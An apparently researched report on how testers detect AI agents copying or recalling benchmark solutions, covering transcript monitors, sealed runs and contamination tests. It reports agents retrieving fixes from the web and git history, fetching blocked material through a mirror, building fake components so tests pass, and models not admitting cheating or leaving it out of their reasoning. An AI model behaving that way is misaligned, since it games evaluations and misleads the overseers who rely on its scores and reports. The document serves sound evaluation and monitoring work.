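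The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but only weakly. On the older tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would be about five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could conceal.

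The drop reflects lost familiarity with the codebase as well as lost recall of solutions. A model that knows Django well finds the right file quickly, as an experienced Django developer would, and renaming everything removes that legitimate advantage too. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions on the original code and 217 on the disguised version, but submitted the same repair both times. It had lost its familiarity with the layout, but we can't tell whether it still remembered the repair.

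### Comparing older and newer tasks

A model cannot have memorised a solution that did not exist when its training data was collected. Testers therefore compare its scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date that data ends. Developers do not always publish the cutoff. Where Wu and colleagues had no date, they assumed the cutoff was three months before the model's release.

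Take an invented example. An agent solves 28 of 40 older tasks (70 per cent) and 18 of 40 newer ones (45 per cent), a gap of 25 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.107,

or about 10.7 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z ≈ 2.3. If the agent were equally good at both kinds of task, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in fifty. The true gap could still be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points, so the example gives little idea of its size.

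It also does not establish the cause. An agent that remembers nothing might solve 75 per cent of easy tasks and 25 per cent of hard ones. If the older set has 36 easy tasks and four hard ones, the agent should solve 28 (27 easy and one hard). If the newer set has 16 easy and 24 hard, it should solve 18 (12 easy and six hard). The scores are again 70 and 45 per cent, with the same z, without any recall. Newer sets are quite likely to contain more hard tasks in practice, because benchmark designers often look for harder tasks once models do well on the old ones.

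Testing a second model whose training ended before either set appeared is one way to separate the two explanations. If its score also falls by 25 points, the newer tasks are probably just harder. If it does equally well on both sets, recall better explains the first model's gap. But 40 tasks per set are too few for this comparison. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error rises to about 15 points, so a 25-point difference can no longer be clearly distinguished from chance.

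*LiveBrowseComp* used people as the control. Its benchmark of the same name, published in May 2026, has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Annotators started from news reports and databases of films, games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. They avoided widely reported events, which a model might learn quickly through later training. Reviewers checked that no older page could replace the recent evidence, and discarded questions that any of three independent annotators solved within half an hour.

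On the new questions, all 11 models tested scored below 2 per cent without search and between 28.0 and 43.2 per cent with it, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 per cent on BrowseComp. The paper puts the drop at 25 to 40 points, but its results for individual models range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions.

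People who had not helped write the questions solved 30 per cent of those they tried from BrowseComp and 31 per cent from LiveBrowseComp, in similar amounts of time. A general rise in difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the newer questions could still be harder for agents alone. All the agents used one search service, and if it covered obscure new pages poorly, they would have struggled for reasons unrelated to memory. The benchmark will also age, so the result below 2 per cent applies only to the models tested.

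Old coding benchmarks have few tasks created after current models' training cutoffs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues, who compared SWE-bench with issues from outside it and found that models did worse on the outside issues. Wu and colleagues instead split the existing tasks by whether a model had probably seen their fixes.

The method has two steps. The first is to give the model the beginnings of code snippets from a project and count how often it completes them exactly. The snippets recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. On Python projects, models completed about 8 per cent of such snippets by chance, so a much higher rate suggests that the project was in the training data. The second step is to check whether the repair was still part of the project just before the training cutoff. If so, the task is counted as seen. On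 three open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen tasks well.

For the Claude 4 models, this left 174 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks as unseen. The top submission on the leaderboard, which used a ByteDance model, solved 78.8 per cent of all tasks and 74.7 per cent of the unseen ones. Across the top ten, the success rate was 5.2 to 11.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on unseen tasks than on all tasks. The drop exceeded 20 per cent on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but at most 25 of those were unseen, so one or two tasks could change the figure considerably.

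The models may also have seen some of the repairs labelled "unseen". Most of the benchmark's repairs are older than the models, and many count as unseen only because developers later rewrote the code. A model could still have learned them from an earlier copy, the discussion of the bug, or the benchmark's own files. This makes it harder to interpret the fall in relative loss from 42.5 per cent for a model from 2023 to 5.2 per cent for one from 2025. Newer models may rely less on memory, or they may have seen more of the supposedly unseen repairs.

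A model can fail a task even when it has seen the repair. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all of the top ten submissions failed, although the models had probably seen the repairs. In 16 of these tasks, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Canary strings and the order of a dataset

Some tests look for traces of a benchmark's files rather than its answers. A model that can reproduce a benchmark's canary string must have seen text containing it, because the string can't be guessed. But that text might have been a page about the benchmark without the answers. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen a copy of the benchmark that lacked it, or seen the string too few times to memorise it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings, which is a better use for them than detection.

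*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that relies on the order of a dataset's questions and needs no canary string. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model that trained on the file might, because it may have memorised the sequence.

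A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the tester can compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders. The simplest test is to count how many shuffles get a higher probability than the original. With 99 shuffles, the strongest possible result is that none do, which would happen by chance one time in a hundred. To get stronger evidence with less computation, Oren and colleagues split the dataset into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the original order. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero.

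They trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. The test caught every set that appeared ten or more times, with odds of billions to one against a chance result, and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it became reliable at around four copies. They found little sign of contamination in the publicly available models of the time. Only one benchmark gave a low p-value, a set of science questions tested on Mistral-7B, and that result was borderline given how many combinations they had tried. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across languages, later used the same test and flagged several multilingual benchmarks in three models of similar size.

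The order test controls false alarms better than most methods, but it has become hard to use on the leading models because it requires the probabilities behind a model's output, and many companies provide only the text. It also requires a file whose order is arbitrary and which the model saw nearly word for word, so it would miss a model that learned a bug's repair from the project's own code. A positive result applies to the whole file and cannot show that the model recalled the answer to any particular question.

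A negative result from a statistical test is weaker still. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that further training can hide most of the signs such tests rely on while leaving the scores inflated.

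## Inspecting transcripts and outputs for signs of copying

When an agent copies a solution during a run, the transcript usually shows the search, the page it returned and what the agent did next. There is no such record of the source when an agent recalls a solution from training. Evaluations at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Because of this volume, testers have language models read most of them, and people check what the models flag.

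### Reading a single run

The inspector first checks the task's rules for what the agent was allowed to read, then lists every source the agent opened, including local files, installed software, error messages and web pages. In one of CAISI's cases, o3 installed the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the fix in its source code. In another, agents found the answer to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible. Some of this work is easy to automate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that PaperBench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research papers, searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the matches for review.

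It helps to have a second record that the agent cannot alter. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find cheap ways to process millions of similar items. Its experiments sent all the agents' web traffic through a proxy that logged each request. If an agent downloads a file and later deletes it, the request is still in the log.

The inspector then looks for where a tool first returned the answer, because that is when the agent could first see it. Search results may quote the answer before the agent opens a page. The agent may also open a file that contains the answer and never see it, because tools often cut long files short. One of Sonthalia and colleagues' agents opened a file of more than two million items, saw the first 49 lines and concluded that there were only 49 items. It would have missed any answer further down the file.

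The next step is to compare the agent's work before and after it first saw the public solution. In an invented run of 60 steps, an agent is looking for a bug. Until step 30 it edits the part of the program that reads dates. At step 31 it opens a forum thread that attributes the bug to the program's cache, and at step 32 it leaves the date code and starts on the cache. The agent very probably got the diagnosis from the thread. If it had already written a working cache repair at step 25, the thread could at most have confirmed its diagnosis. Real cases can be even clearer. GPT-5 found a Cybench answer in an online walkthrough and submitted it in its next turn.

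Finally, the inspector compares the output with known solutions, and a person checks each flagged case against the original record. This check is easier if the automated reviewer must cite its evidence. CAISI's reviewers return message numbers, and Shao and colleagues' program rejects any finding that cites an event or file that isn't in the record.

### CAISI's review of its own tests

CAISI searched its past evaluations in this way and published the results in late 2025. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the design. Three language models review each transcript, and each receives the run's score, the intended solution (such as the official bug fix or a puzzle write-up), and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and includes a category for anything else. Each model rates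 its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported findings that averaged at least 5. People checked every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

On Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles, the review found four solves that used answers or walkthroughs from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which each model attempted once, it found two copied solves, both by o3, which had read newer versions of the code. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes in the projects' histories, but never at the reference fix for the bug it was working on.

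These low counts are minimum figures. CAISI says its tool may have missed cases and that the results show what the tool detected, not how the models behave in general. The human check removed false alarms but could not find copying that the reviewers had missed. To estimate how much they missed, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts the reviewers had cleared. Even if a sample of 100 contained no copying, up to about 3 per cent of the rest still might. The counts are also a poor basis for ranking models, because CAISI had collected the runs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on different benchmarks.

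CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because it is easier to discard false alarms than to notice missed cases. Some early versions flagged every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. The second rule suits hacking puzzles, where an agent that copies the answer skips the intended attack. It would work badly for bug repairs, where a close match to the expected solution is suspicious because copied repairs look just like it.

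The reviewers improved as CAISI gave them more context. At first they often couldn't tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the score. They also raised many false alarms on hacking puzzles, whose designers hide the secret strings in many different places, until CAISI supplied the intended solutions. When the three reviewers disagreed, the rubric was often unclear, so CAISI rewrote it.

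*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of Cybench, found far more signs of cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 of the puzzles. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1 per cent) showed signs of it. The models were newer than those CAISI reviewed and had dedicated web search tools. The audit also flagged successful runs in which the agent searched for a walkthrough or looked for the answer on its own machine, even if it found nothing. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that CAISI's reviewers missed many cases.

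### How often automated judges are wrong

Kouremetis and colleagues began with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read each transcript from beginning to end. When they read several hundred transcripts themselves, they found the judge did well on short ones but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. This is a serious weakness because the average transcript in the study had about 111 messages.

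They therefore added a program that searches every message for telltale patterns, such as a web search that includes the name of the competition a puzzle came from. The program checks late messages as reliably as early ones, but it can't take context into account. In a hacking task, reading a secret file on the target machine may be the goal, while reading one on the agent's own machine is cheating. So the judge reconsiders each case that only the program flagged, and a person settles any remaining disputes. If the judge and the program agree that a run is clean, that verdict normally stands without a human check.

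To handle long transcripts, Shao and colleagues' method, HackDetect, first picks out suspicious events and then shows them one at a time to the judge, which can also open nearby parts of the transcript. They tested it on 53 transcripts from Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark for which agents can often find the solution in a published paper. People had labelled 38 of these as copying, 12 as genuine derivations and three as answers from memory. The judge caught 29 of the 38 and wrongly flagged two of the 12, giving a precision of 94 per cent (29 of 31 flags were correct) and a recall of 76 per cent.

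That precision would fall on a benchmark where copying is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs involve copying and the judge makes errors at the same rates. It would catch about 38 of the 50 but also flag about 158 of the 950 honest runs, so only about one flag in five would be correct. An error rate based on 12 transcripts is very rough, but the example shows why a person should confirm each case before anyone accuses an agent of copying.

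Sonthalia and colleagues gave their judge more evidence. The judge was itself an agent, running on GLM 5.3 Flash, and could examine the tested agent's files, reasoning and tool calls, the proxy's log and the correct answers. It had to decide whether the tested agent had obtained the test's answers, or a model trained on them, and used them in its submission. The judge was to call a run contaminated if it was certain that the tested agent had used them, and clean if the tested agent had accessed them but the judge was certain that it had not used them. If there was access but the judge could not tell whether the tested agent had used them, a person was to review the case.

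The judge examined all 60 runs in the main experiment, two for each combination of ten models and three tasks. It found 59 clean and one contaminated, and referred none to a person. The task in the contaminated run was to recognise AI-written text. The proxy blocked the usual download site, so the agent fetched a ready-made detector from a mirror site. The detector's training data included the benchmark's own dataset. Sonthalia and colleagues also blocked the mirror, repeated the run and used the new result.

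Sonthalia and colleagues report no test of the judge against human labels or planted cases, so it is hard to know how much to trust the other 59 verdicts. The one case it caught was easy, since the agent had described the download in its closing summary. The clean verdicts are more believable because the proxy blocked the known sources of answers and recorded the agents' other requests.

If a monitor finds no copying, that is weaker evidence when developers have trained the model against that monitor. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team penalised a coding agent during training whenever a monitor caught it taking a shortcut. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that the monitor flagged fell from 37.8 to 1.3 per cent. The agent may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have learned ones that the monitor doesn't recognise. The total pass rate, including flagged runs,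 fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, which suggests that the agent gave up some shortcuts that had worked. To catch new shortcuts, the team had a reviewer model regularly examine recent runs during training, and added the ones it found to the monitor's list.

### Comparing text with known solutions

The simplest check is to look for identical wording. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a written description of a game or physical setting into a working simulation. One of its agents searches the web for missing details, so it might find the reference program that the benchmark uses for scoring. Hu and colleagues compared everything the agent retrieved for each task with that program, and counted the task as contaminated if any ten consecutive words or code tokens, split at spaces, appeared in both. They found no such overlap in the 151 tasks they checked,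 which came from three benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the agent did not retrieve the reference programs word for word. The result is unsurprising, because Hu and colleagues had also blocked several sites that hosted the benchmarks or their source code. But the check misses paraphrases. Changing one word in every ten is enough to avoid a match, and in code a different variable name or an extra space counts as a change. The check would also miss a page that explained the solution in plain English. Because it compares the reference with what the agent read, not with what it wrote, it can detect exposure but cannot show that the agent used what it read. Wang and colleagues' detectors, which look for leaked questions and answers in search results, have the same limit.

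Comparing the agent's output with a published solution comes closer to showing that the agent used it, but the two may be similar because both are right. On Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues found that answers closely following the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. They attribute the difference to copying. Copying probably explains some of it, but an agent that derived the result correctly would also agree with the paper and score well.

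The useful similarities are those that correctness does not require. Suppose, to invent an example, that a published program calls one of its helper functions "settle", tests four special cases in an odd order and gives up after seven attempts. None of this affects whether the program works. If an independent programmer would make each of these choices one time in twenty, the chance of making all three is

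1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000.

If an agent's program shares all three choices, copying looks likely, but how likely depends on how common copying is. The 1 in 8,000 figure is the chance that an independent solver would match, which people easily mistake for the chance that a matching agent was independent. Suppose one agent in 100 copies, and copiers always reproduce all three choices. In 800,000 runs, copiers would produce 8,000 matches and independent solvers 99, so a match would almost certainly mean copying. If only one agent in 10,000 copies, copiers would produce 80 matches and independent solvers about 100, so a match would be slightly more likely to be a coincidence.

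The inspector also has to pick the three choices before looking at the agent's program. A long program may contain 30 arbitrary choices. If an independent solver has a one in twenty chance of matching each, it will match at least three of them about 19 per cent of the time. An inspector who searches for matches and multiplies only their probabilities would report a probability of 1 in 8,000 or lower, instead of 19 per cent.

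Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the choices are independent, and often they are not. One choice may lead to the next, as when a function's name suggests the names of its variables. Several may come from the same textbook, style guide or project convention. If 1 in 20 programmers makes the first choice, and those who do have an even chance of making each of the others, the chance of all three is 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 80. The problem is worse if a language model wrote the published solution, since the agent may share that model's habits without having seen its solution.

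Testers can measure such habits by having the same agent solve the task many times in sealed runs and counting how often the choices occur together. A few hundred runs would reveal a 1 in 80 coincidence but could not confirm odds of 1 in 8,000. The choices might also recur in sealed runs because the model remembers the solution from training. An inspector therefore can't tell from a match alone whether the agent copied the solution during the run or recalled it, and has to check the transcript to see whether the agent ever opened the solution.

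Comparing outputs can't reveal copying when a task has only one correct answer. Everyone who solves a Cybench puzzle submits the same secret string, so a reviewer can only tell whether an agent copied it by looking at how the agent got it.

### Whether to believe the agent's account

An inspector could ask the agent whether it looked up the solution. In the hacking tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor caught every model in the analysis attempting to cheat in some of its runs. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules. These results cover several kinds of cheating, including attacks on the testing system, so they don't show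 how honestly models report copying.

An agent's denial that it copied is weak evidence, but an admission is still useful because the inspector can check it against the record, as with the agent that named the detector it had downloaded.

Even when nobody is questioning it, a model can use information without saying so in the reasoning it writes as it works. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with hints about the answers. In many cases where a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. AISI found that in long agent runs, models often did not discuss the cheating action in their reasoning, and that they sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

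Testers can't always read a model's full reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that AISI's monitor flagged. Even AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Other testers may receive only a summary, as Sonthalia and colleagues did for an OpenAI model.

An inspector who can't see the agent's reasoning can still see what it did. In the invented bug hunt, the inspector could see the switch from the date code to the cache from the edits alone. Hidden reasoning matters most when the agent has written nothing down before it sees the answer. For example, a mathematical agent may think for a long time, open a paper and then produce a complete proof. If its reasoning is hidden, the inspector can't tell whether it had the proof before opening the paper.

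### From exposure to dependence

Even a complete transcript that shows the agent reading the solution doesn't establish that it needed to. The Qwen Team found that agents looked for an outside fix in 7.0 per cent of runs, and that these runs succeeded 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for all runs. Searching for a fix is therefore weak evidence that the agent depended on one, although the runs in which agents retrieved a solution succeeded considerably more often.

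Kouremetis and colleagues' results show that a count of flagged runs can be a misleading guide to what a model can solve. Without instructions about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, but 11 of those runs showed signs of cheating. The researchers credit the model with the other eight and call its score inflated by a factor of 2.4. When told not to look up solutions, the model passed 20 puzzles, and none of those runs showed signs of cheating. GPT-5.4's unflagged passes rose from two to nine. Both models could evidently solve many more of the puzzles than their first unflagged scores suggested.

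The instruction did not make every model more successful. Under a harsher version that threatened automatic failure, Opus 4.8 passed only 14 puzzles, though the audit found no attempt to cheat in any of its runs, including failed ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once under each set of instructions, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Agents can also still open the walkthroughs online, whatever the instruction. Repeating the puzzles behind the 11 flagged passes several times, with the solutions out of reach, would better test whether those passes depended on published solutions.

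## Running the task again with the solution removed or falsified

An agent depended on a published solution if it would have failed without it. Nobody can observe this in a finished run, because the agent saw the solution. But a tester can repeat the task under changed conditions and compare the results. The tester can remove the solution, which is called a sealed run, or leave a source in place but change the answer in it and see whether the agent's answer changes too.

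Either way, the tester learns how often the agent succeeds under each condition, not how it reached its answer in one particular run.

### Cursor's sealed runs

Jain's study at Cursor combined a transcript audit with sealed runs. Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, "Max", on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read each task description and full transcript and judged whether Claude had retrieved the known fix. The auditor did not know which runs had passed. It concluded that Claude had retrieved the fix rather than derived it in 63 per cent of the successful runs.

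The study also reports that the agent found the fix on the public web in 57 per cent of runs and in the stored history in 9 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 63 per cent. If no run did both, about 482 runs retrieved a fix, but only about 401 of them can have passed. The other 81 would then make up most of the 94 failures, which would be odd if the agent was copying working code. Some runs may have done both, or the percentages may not be shares of all runs. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, interprets them as shares of the shortcuts. The study reports no check of the auditor against human judgement, so the 63 per cent is also somewhat uncertain.

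Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the project's history with a single snapshot of the current files, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except through a proxy that lets the agent install software from approved package registries. The score for Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Cursor applied both restrictions at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drops.

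Cursor sells a coding product that competes with Anthropic's, and it promotes its own private benchmark, so it gains if people distrust a rival's score on a public benchmark. But its own model's score fell more, and Jain says Cursor does not consider Composer's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score reliable.

### How many of the lookups the agent needed

The Opus agent retrieved the solutions for 63 per cent of its successes but lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them, probably because it could have solved most of those tasks anyway.

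An 87.1 per cent score on 731 tasks is about 637 passes, and 63 per cent of those is about 401. The sealed score of 73.0 per cent is about 534 passes, which is 103 fewer. If all 103 lost passes came from the 401 tasks with a retrieved fix, the agent solved the remaining 298 without it:

(401 − 103) / 401 ≈ 0.74.

So the agent could probably have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose solutions it looked up.

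This estimate assumes that the auditor classified the runs correctly, that the seal held, and that gains and losses cancelled out on the other 330 tasks, which the agent had either passed without retrieval (236) or failed (94). If the agent lost some of the 236 in the sealed run, fewer of the 103 losses came from retrieved fixes, and the true share is higher than the estimated three quarters. If it passed some of the 94, the share is lower. But even if it passed all 330, it would still have needed 204 of the 401 to reach 534 passes. So if the audit and the seal were sound, the agent solved at least half of the 401 tasks without retrieving a fix.

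Dan and colleagues followed the individual tasks, so their result does not depend on the assumption about the others. With GitHub blocked, their frontier model solved 237 of the 351 copied tasks (68 per cent), which is close to the estimate from Cursor's figures. Scale AI, which produced the result, maintains the benchmark and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

The difference matters when a tester scores a run that involved a lookup. If Cursor had counted every retrieved success as a failure, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32 per cent (236 of 731), less than half of its sealed score. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind. If the team cannot switch off an agent's access to the stored history, it fails any otherwise successful run in which the agent inspected that history. This is a reasonable way to keep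 copied solutions out of a score, but the score no longer estimates what the agent can do. The penalty also fails an agent that read only old versions of the code.

The three-quarters figure applies to one strong model on one benchmark. The same calculation can't be done for Composer 2.5 because Cursor did not publish what share of its successes were retrieved. Composer lost 28 per cent of its passes under the seal, while Opus lost 16 per cent. Composer's larger loss may mean that its passes depended more on the lookups it made, or that it made more of them.

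### Removing only the stored history

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, tested one of the two routes separately. They ran models on SWE-bench Pro in the public environments, whose stored history includes later versions of the code, and in sanitised copies with the same files but no later history. Neither version had internet access. Each model attempted every task five times, so each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and two scores less than about 2.3 points apart could easily differ by chance.

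The table gives some of the results. "Direct leakage" is the share of tasks that the agent passed after displaying the exact fix from the history.

| Model | Public environment | Sanitised environment | Fall in points | Direct leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |
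| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 | 18.11% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 49.68% | 1.72 | 2.60% |

Most models' scores barely changed. Of the 13 proprietary models compared, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell by more than chance would explain. The direct leakage figure is a minimum, because an agent can also learn the fix from a neighbouring version or a developer's message. These indirect leaks may explain why Opus 4.6 fell more than its direct leakage would suggest.

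GPT-5.4's score fell by less than its direct leakage rate. Even if all the lost solves were on tasks where it had viewed the exact fix, it could still solve more than a third of those tasks without the fix. For Qwen3-Coder Next, the share is about a fifth. Both are rough minimum estimates, but together with Cursor's results they suggest that weaker models more often need the solutions they look up.

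A small drop in score when the fixes are removed does not mean that the leak is harmless. Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to study the project's history before editing any file. With that instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.81 per cent in an environment that still held the fixes, 17 points above its sanitised score. With the ordinary prompt, the same leak had raised its score by less than two points, because the model rarely looked for the stored fixes even though it could benefit from them.

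Different prompts may also help explain why two studies disagree about Opus 4.6. In Jain's study, the model lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, even though Cursor closed the web route as well as the history. Gupta and colleagues found that it lost almost seven points when only the history was closed. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain notes that attempts to find the fix became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. A fall measured in one harness is therefore a poor correction for a score from another.

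*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, reports the same kind of test on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. The software that built the environments had removed later versions of the code from Python projects but not from those in other languages. After the team removed the remaining later versions, none of eight models scored higher than before. If those versions had made no difference, all eight scores would fall by chance only about one time in 256, ignoring ties. Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points. In Cursor's runs on the same benchmark, its score fell by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the reasoning setting.

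### Whether the seal held

A sealed run tests whether the agent depends on the published solution only if the agent cannot reach it. Le and colleagues point out that web search and the stored history lead to the same fix, so closing only one is not enough. How testers block the network also matters. CAIS blocked a list of GitHub addresses and warned that its measures might not be comprehensive. *Arctic-SWE* adds that an agent can see and undo restrictions that exist only as settings on its own machine, so its team enforces restrictions at the network level. Dan and colleagues allow the agent's environment to contact only the server that runs the model.

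*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* recommends that, after a solution is removed, capable agents attempt the task afresh and their new transcripts be audited. Repeating the steps by which an earlier agent reached the solution, and confirming that they now fail, can miss other leaks. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the team had removed the fix from the stored history, and the recorded steps no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the team deleted that copy, two models made four more attempts. None reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately. These results are evidence only for the agents and the number of attempts tried.

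The same paper shows that how much agents depend on an available solution can vary widely by task. In a bug repair task, the original agent had copied the fix from the history, but new agents passed legitimately after the fix was removed. Another task asked for a digital description of an industrial robot's links and joints. Three models had each found an existing description in a different place online, so the team blocked all outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed.

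Agents may also respond to a seal by gaming the grader. In Dan and colleagues' experiments, three models that could not download a missing software component built a fake one outside the code they were supposed to change. The tests then passed in the environment where the agent had worked, but failed when the team applied only the agent's code changes to a fresh copy. Without that second check, these solutions would have counted as solves in the sealed score.

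Evaluators can remove the solution without removing everything that resembles a leak. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor made from ten changes to its own code. Agents had retrieved the reference solution in 49 of 339 runs, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it in the other 17. The company removed later versions of the code and blocked GitHub, but kept the history from before each task, which a developer would normally have. When it reran the benchmark, the ranking changed and the new logs contained no later versions. Only two agents tried to fetch more history after finding it cut off.

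### Correct and false answers in AcquaBench

An agent may do worse in a sealed run for reasons other than the missing answer. Blocking a site can also change what else the agent reads and how long it keeps searching. The test in which Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face had this limitation. Luo and Peng designed AcquaBench to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of its source.

AcquaBench gives an agent the same question under three conditions:

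- **CLEAN** contains only the information that the benchmark authorises.
- **GOLD** adds a sentence with the correct answer to one of the sources.
- **SHAM** adds the same sentence to the same source, but with a wrong answer.

Luo and Peng take the wrong answer from another question in the set, choosing one of the same type and approximate length as the correct answer. One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In CLEAN, the agent gave three names and was wrong. In GOLD, a source contained the name Alain Robbe-Grillet, and the agent answered correctly. In SHAM, the source contained a wrong name instead, and the agent gave that name.

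GOLD − CLEAN is the total change in the success rate when the correct answer becomes available, so it is the better guide to how much a leak raises a score. But part of that change could come from altering the source rather than from the answer. GOLD − SHAM controls for this, because the two conditions differ only in whether the supplied answer is right. If the agent ignored the supplied answer, GOLD − SHAM would be about zero.

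The main experiment used 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Three models answered each question through each of four interfaces: a document search, a lookup tool, a memory store and messages from another agent. This gave 540 attempts per model in each condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
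| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

For all three models, GOLD − SHAM is well above what chance would produce. Even for Qwen2.5-32B, the 95 per cent interval runs from 13.5 to 24.8 points. Success did follow the supplied answer. But 19.1 to 25.9 points is not the amount by which the leak inflated the scores, because the wrong answers also did harm:

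GOLD − SHAM = (GOLD − CLEAN) + (CLEAN − SHAM).

For Llama, the correct answer raised the score by about 18 points and the wrong one lowered it by about 8. An ordinary leak supplies correct answers, so a contaminated score would reflect only the 18-point gain.

A further check with Llama shows why the SHAM condition is necessary. Luo and Peng matched the wording and style of the planted sentences more strictly and reran the 135 questions through the document search. Llama failed 80 of them in CLEAN. Of those 80, it answered 35 correctly in GOLD and 11 in SHAM, even though SHAM supplied a wrong answer. Llama was not sampling its words at random, so the altered text must have changed how it reached its answers. An agent that fails without a source and succeeds with it has therefore not necessarily taken the answer from that source, and a single comparison between a sealed and an unsealed run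 can be misleading.

### When the answer is spread over two sources

Luo and Peng also tested whether a program could recognise these cases from the transcript. For each source that the agent saw, their detector calculates the fraction of the question's words that the source contains and the fraction of the agent's answer that it contains. It multiplies the two and takes the highest result:

score = max over sources of (question coverage × answer coverage).

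A page that contains both the question and the answer gets a high score. The main experiment compared runs in which the agent failed in CLEAN but succeeded after seeing the GOLD source with runs in which it succeeded in CLEAN. When one run of each kind was picked at random, the first kind had the higher score 93 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

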